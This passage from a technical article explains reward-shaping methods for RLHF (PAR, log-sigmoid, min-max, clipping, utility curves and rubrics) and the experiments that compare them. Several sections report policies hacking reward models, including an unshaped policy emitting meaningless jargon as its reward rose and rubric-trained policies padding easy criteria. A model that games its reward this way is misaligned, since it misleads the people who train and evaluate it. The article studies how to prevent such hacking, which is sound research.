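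The logarithm also helps when engineers combine rewards. Suppose answer 1 beats the reference 90% of the time on helpfulness and 90% on harmlessness, while answer 2 does so 45% and 99% of the time. The raw rewards have the same sum for both answers. The log-sigmoids sum to log(0.9 × 0.9) for answer 1 and log(0.45 × 0.99) for answer 2, and with β = 1 this difference raises the odds of answer 1 over answer 2 by a factor of 1.8. If the two judgements are independent, each product is the probability that the answer beats the reference on both helpfulness and harmlessness.

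The experiments used a small PaLM 2 model from Google, Anthropic's helpful and harmless conversations, and a range of KL coefficients. Two separate models judged the results. At a given KL divergence, policies trained with the transformed reward generally won more often than those trained with the raw reward, and the advantage was larger when the policy had to be both helpful and harmless.

### Min-max scaling, clipping and utility functions

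Min-max scaling subtracts the lowest reward seen so far and divides by the difference between the highest and the lowest. The result lies between 0 and 1, but the relative spacing of the rewards stays the same. If the extremes are 20 apart, training on the scaled reward with β = 0.005 has the same optimum as training on the raw reward with β = 0.1. Min-max scaling therefore strengthens the KL penalty, and strengthens it further whenever a new reward falls outside the previous range.

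Fu and colleagues tested clipping rewards to within one standard deviation of the mean. The mean and standard deviation are running estimates that change during training.

In *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models*, Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues (2025) borrow a curve from economics, where an extra unit of a good is worth less to someone who already has plenty. Below a threshold τ, their reward is a straight line with an adjustable slope. Above it, with C = r − τ + 1, the reward is

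(C^(1−γ) − 1)/(1 − γ), or log C when γ = 1

The reward has an upper limit of 1/(γ − 1) when γ is above 1. The best setting in the paper's search was γ = 1, with a slope of 2 below a threshold of 0, so the recommended reward has no upper or lower limit.

The next table shows how much of a raw gap of 2 remains after each transformation. The assumed values are a reference reward of 0, running extremes of −10 and 10 for min-max scaling, and a running mean of 0 and standard deviation of 3 for clipping.

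| Transformation | From −6 to −4 | From 0 to 2 | From 4 to 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Sigmoid (PAR) | 0.016 | 0.38 | 0.016 |
| Log-sigmoid | 1.98 | 0.57 | 0.016 |
| Min-max | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Clipping | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Utility curve, γ = 1 | 4 | 1.10 | 0.34 |

The sigmoid shrinks the difference between a poor answer and a dangerous one to almost nothing, while the log-sigmoid preserves it and the utility curve doubles it. An engineer who worries most about rare, very bad responses therefore has a reason to prefer a reward with no lower bound.

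Maura-Rivero and colleagues tested the curve on a Gemma model with 2 billion parameters, transforming only the harmlessness reward. A language model compared the new policy's answers with those of a policy trained on the plain sum of the two rewards. Excluding ties, the new policy won 75% of the comparisons on harmlessness and 52% on helpfulness. The steeper slope below the threshold seems to matter more than the flattening above it. With the slope alone, the policy won 65% on harmlessness and 60% on helpfulness. With the flattening alone, it became evasive and won only 7% on helpfulness. The threshold is somewhat arbitrary, because a raw reward of 0 can mean different things for different prompts.

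### The PAR experiment

Fu and colleagues compared several of these methods on Gemma2-2B. They fine-tuned it on the preferred responses in UltraFeedback and trained a reward model that ordered about 70% of test pairs correctly. They then trained the policies for one pass over about 33,000 prompts with PPO, which also trains a second network, the critic, to predict future rewards. They used the language model DeepSeek-V3 to compare each policy's answers to the AlpacaEval 2 prompts with those of the fine-tuned starting model.

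| Reward in policy training | Length-controlled win rate | Average length | MT-Bench score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model, no PPO | 50.0% | 899 | 4.56 |
| Unshaped | 0.1% | 2,008 | 1.93 |
| Standardised | 0.03% | 3,183 | 1.51 |
| Clipped | 0.0% | 3,096 | 1.26 |
| Log-sigmoid | 47.6% | 1,556 | 4.82 |
| Min-max | 67.0% | 1,159 | 4.88 |
| PAR | 70.8% | 1,207 | 5.06 |

The policy trained without reward shaping learned to exploit the reward model. Its learned reward kept rising while its win rate fell. In one example, a user asked for slides about chip design in aerospace, and the policy produced a meaningless string of technical and celestial terms.

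The 0.1% figure comes from a fixed stopping point, after this collapse. Earlier checkpoints of the same policy were much better. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that PAR has a limited effect on the win rate of the best checkpoint. Its main benefit is that training a little too long doesn't ruin the policy. When Fu and colleagues extended training to two passes, PAR's win rate stayed high while min-max scaling's declined.

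Averaging the weights of five reward models, with no bound, also worked, giving a win rate of 60.7%. But adding a squared penalty with a coefficient of 0.005 while fitting the reward model gave a win rate of 0%.

#### The reward ceiling

Fu and colleagues tested the upper limit more directly by capping rewards at 5, with no lower limit, and training for two passes. The ceiling reduced reward hacking, and a lower ceiling reduced it more. Raising the KL coefficient from 0.01 to 0.1 had a similar effect, lowering the learned reward but improving the win rate. This suggests that the benefit comes from limiting the total pressure on the reward, and that a ceiling is one way to do it.

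The likelihood-ratio guarantee can't explain PAR's success, because the main experiments used β = 0.005. At that value, the largest permitted factor is e^100, or about 3 × 10⁴³, which is too large to constrain the policy in practice. PAR must instead have helped by affecting the course of training. Once a response wins nearly every predicted comparison, the policy gains almost nothing by raising that response's score further.

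Fu and colleagues put more weight on the critic, which predicts very large rewards poorly and then misleads the policy. They prove that the variance of the discounted total reward is at most 1/(1 − γ)², where γ is now the discount factor, but with their γ of 0.999 this limit is one million. A simpler argument is stronger because each response gets a single PAR reward between 0 and 1, so its variance can't exceed 0.25, although the KL terms add some more. The measured critic loss was indeed smaller and steadier with PAR.

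#### Why clipping failed

The policy trained on clipped rewards collapsed completely, even though those rewards also lie in a finite range at any moment. The most likely reason is that the range moves. Suppose the rewards start with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2, so the ceiling, one standard deviation above the mean, is 2. The policy then learns to average 2, with the same spread. Once these later responses make up half of the total, the running mean is 1, the running standard deviation is 2.2 and the ceiling is 3.2. A policy that exploits the reward model therefore raises its own ceiling. The fixed ceiling of 5 cut off rewards just as abruptly and reduced hacking, so the abrupt cutoff probably didn't cause the collapse.

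A fixed range isn't enough either. Fu and colleagues tried a steeper sigmoid shifted to the right, σ(3(x − 3)), where x is the centred reward. It stays between 0 and 1, but at x = 0, where training starts, its slope is nearly 700 times smaller than PAR's. The policy learned slowly at first and later began to hack the reward. They conclude that a good transformation should rise quickly at the start and then level off gradually.

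#### A smaller effect under GRPO

In a second set of experiments, Fu and colleagues trained four models on Anthropic's helpfulness data. With PPO and an unshaped reward, Gemma2-9B's win rate fell to zero and Llama-3.1-8B also collapsed, while PAR kept both stable. Qwen3-4B-Base didn't collapse with either reward.

PAR made less difference under GRPO, an algorithm that has no critic and compares each response with others to the same prompt. On Llama-3.1-8B, the win rate of the policy trained on the unshaped reward fell from about 68% to 52%, while PAR's ended near 62%. On Qwen3-4B-Base, the unshaped reward did slightly better, ending at 84% against PAR's 81%. Fu and colleagues see this as support for their view that PAR works mainly by stabilising the critic.

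GRPO also partly undoes the bound, because it subtracts the mean reward of each group of responses and divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose five responses have rewards 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8 above a single reference. Their PAR rewards run from 0.982 to 0.9997, but GRPO rescales them to run from −1.9 to 0.8. The policy therefore still gets a strong training signal, even though every response is on the flat part of the sigmoid.

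#### What the judges can establish

DeepSeek-V3 is surely reliable enough to distinguish nonsense from a normal answer, so the collapse of the unshaped policy is not in doubt. The ranking of PAR and min-max scaling is less certain. Their win rates differ by 3.8 percentage points, and each has a standard error of roughly 1.6 points from the choice of AlpacaEval's 805 prompts. The random seed and the judge's biases add more uncertainty.

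Two of the researchers also judged 200 comparisons between PAR policies and the starting model, using the helpfulness data. One preferred the PAR policy 70.0% of the time and the other 71.5%, close to the 68.5% from GPT-5-nano, the AI judge for that experiment. This is good evidence that PAR improved on the starting model, but it doesn't test whether people prefer PAR to another transformation.

The result comes from models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, and a much larger policy might behave differently. DPO matched or beat PAR in several runs, so an engineer with an ordinary dialogue dataset may not need reward shaping.

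### Heavy-tailed reward errors

The case for a bound is clearest when a reward model occasionally makes enormous errors. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) write the learned reward as the true reward plus an error. They study what a KL penalty achieves when the learned reward is heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance that it exceeds t shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of t.

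Suppose that chance is 1/t³ under the reference policy. A new policy copies the reference policy 99% of the time and otherwise produces a response with a reward above 1,000. This raises the average reward by about 15, and the KL divergence is about

0.01 × log(0.01 / 10⁻⁹) − 0.01 = 0.15

If the policy does this only once in 10,000 responses, but with rewards above 100,000, the average still rises by about 15, while the KL divergence falls to 0.0024. Their main theorem is that making such responses rarer and their rewards higher can produce any average reward with a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero. If the true reward is light-tailed, its average stays near the reference policy's because almost all responses are unchanged, so all the apparent improvement comes from errors.

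If the chance of a reward above t were e^(−t), the same two policies would have KL divergences of about 10. In the light-tailed case, a small KL divergence guarantees a small change in the average reward. Kwa and colleagues also prove that if the true reward and the error are independent and light-tailed, and the true reward has no upper limit, the average true reward grows without limit as β falls to zero.

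They looked for heavy tails in two open reward models. The reward model Starling 7B-alpha scored 16,000 responses from Llama 2 7B-chat, and the rewards were close to normally distributed. They also searched for token sequences with extreme rewards. The best one scored 2.2, against an average of 0.3, and was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would produce a KL divergence of 13 and raise the average reward by only about 0.02. They found no sign that these models have the dangerous kind of error, though the search covered only a tiny part of all possible sequences.

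#### What a bound repairs

A finite range removes this failure. If rewards lie in a range R, changing a share of the responses can raise the average by at most R times that share. More generally, Pinsker's inequality implies that

gain in average reward ≤ R × √(KL/2)

so a policy with almost no KL divergence has almost no gain. The bound has to apply to each response. Kwa and colleagues note that applying a sigmoid to the average reward instead makes things worse. A few enormous errors can still bring the average close to its limit, and the policy then does best by reducing its KL divergence to zero.

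#### What remains

A bound doesn't help when ordinary-sized errors are concentrated on mediocre responses. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, true quality follows a standard normal distribution. Responses with quality between −1 and 1 have an error with mean 0 and standard deviation 2, and the rest have no error. About 97% of the responses with a learned reward above 3 are mediocre ones with positive errors. Capping the reward at 3 gives them the same reward as the few excellent responses, so the policy still has no signal to separate the two.

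Sometimes the true reward is itself heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent, whose clipped reward would give it no more incentive to avoid a ruinous loss than a large one.

Another option is to change the penalty. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) replaces the KL divergence with a Rényi divergence, a related measure of distance between distributions. The best policy then weights responses by a power of the reward with a cutoff, and this weight grows much more slowly than an exponential. Guarantees for learning under a KL penalty with heavy-tailed errors are still missing, and *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification* (2026) describes them as important future work.

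### Telling very good responses apart

The main objection to a saturating reward is that it stops rewarding real improvement once the policy is good. If two responses score 4 and 6 above the reference, people should prefer the better one 88% of the time. With β = 0.1 and a single reference response, PAR multiplies the odds of the better response over the other by only 1.17. The raw reward would multiply them by 485 million, which is also out of proportion to an 88% preference.

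The engineer can avoid this problem by changing the reference response. If the new one scores 5 on the same scale, the two responses lie 1 below and 1 above it, and PAR multiplies the odds by about 100. This resembles how SE-POPO improves its comparison policy in stages. Changing the reference only helps if the reward model is still reliable among better responses. In Fu and colleagues' experiment, the predicted win rates stopped tracking the judge's once they exceeded about 0.8, which corresponds to a centred reward of 1.4.

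Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, show why errors at the top of the reward range do so much harm. They assume that the reference policy's true rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and that the reward model reorders responses without changing this distribution. The KL divergence is then the same for every ordering. The trained policy's average true reward weights each response in proportion to e^(u/β), where u is the response's learned reward.

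With β = 0.1 and a correct reward model, that average is 0.90. The average stays at 0.90 if the reward model reverses the order of the worse half of responses, but falls to 0.60 if it reverses the order of the better half. Both faulty models order 75% of pairs correctly. These rewards already lie between 0 and 1, so a bound by itself doesn't prevent this drop.

In the same setting, as β approaches zero, the average approaches 1 with a correct reward model, 0.95 with one that gives the best tenth of responses equal rewards, and 0.90 with one that reverses the order of that tenth. Saturation therefore helps only if the reward model would otherwise rank the best responses in the wrong order.

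#### Rubrics as bounded rewards

Zhang and colleagues then tried to rank the best answers more accurately while keeping the reward bounded. They used rubrics, which are lists of weighted criteria for a prompt. One language model writes the criteria, another checks which ones an answer meets, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met, between 0 and 1. Two excellent answers can easily both meet every criterion and tie, so the first model compares two strong answers and adds criteria that separate them.

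They trained Qwen3-8B-Base with GRPO and had GPT-4.1 compare its answers with those of Qwen3-8B. The table gives the win rates.

| Rubric | General prompts | Health | Finance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written from the prompt alone | 31.3% | 21.7% | 37.2% |
| Refined on one pair of good answers | 33.5% | 22.4% | 39.1% |
| Refined on one pair of great answers | 36.8% | 26.5% | 42.2% |
| Refined on four diverse pairs of great answers | 39.7% | 34.4% | 49.6% |

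So a bounded reward can distinguish very good answers if it includes criteria on which they differ. GPT-4.1 also wrote the rubrics, which may have biased them towards its own preferences. But scores also rose from 0.300 to 0.351 on HealthBench, a benchmark whose criteria come from physicians.

Rubrics remain open to hacking. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that most of the weight in the rubrics it examined was on what an answer should contain. Training improved performance on those criteria, but performance on criteria about what to avoid stayed flat or got worse, and the answers became longer and made more incorrect claims. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), policies trained on a weighted sum of medical criteria learned to make up for missing a critical point by meeting several easy ones. Their answers covered more than the untrained model's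 but were less appropriate. Requiring answers to meet groups of criteria jointly fixed much of this, for the same reason that the log-sigmoid favours answers that are both helpful and harmless.

#### How much improvement the data can support

The cost of saturation also depends on how much the reward model could have learned about top responses in the first place. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, study a model in which true rewards follow a normal distribution with standard deviation s. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, they prove that no method can raise the average true reward by more than

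s × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

where p is the share of responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Their experiments, with a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of human annotators, fitted the predicted square root of a logarithm closely.

The largest of those datasets had 300,000 comparisons over 1,000 prompts. If each comparison gives information only about its own prompt, p is 0.001 and the logarithm is 6.4, which allows a gain of at most 3.6 standard deviations. Ten times as many comparisons would raise the maximum to 4.2. Aouad and colleagues conclude that the KL budget should grow with the logarithm of the amount of data, because a budget larger than that mostly lets the policy exploit errors. When R = 1, the limit of R/β keeps the KL divergence below 6.4 if β is at least 0.16, which is about 30 times the coefficient in the main PAR experiments.
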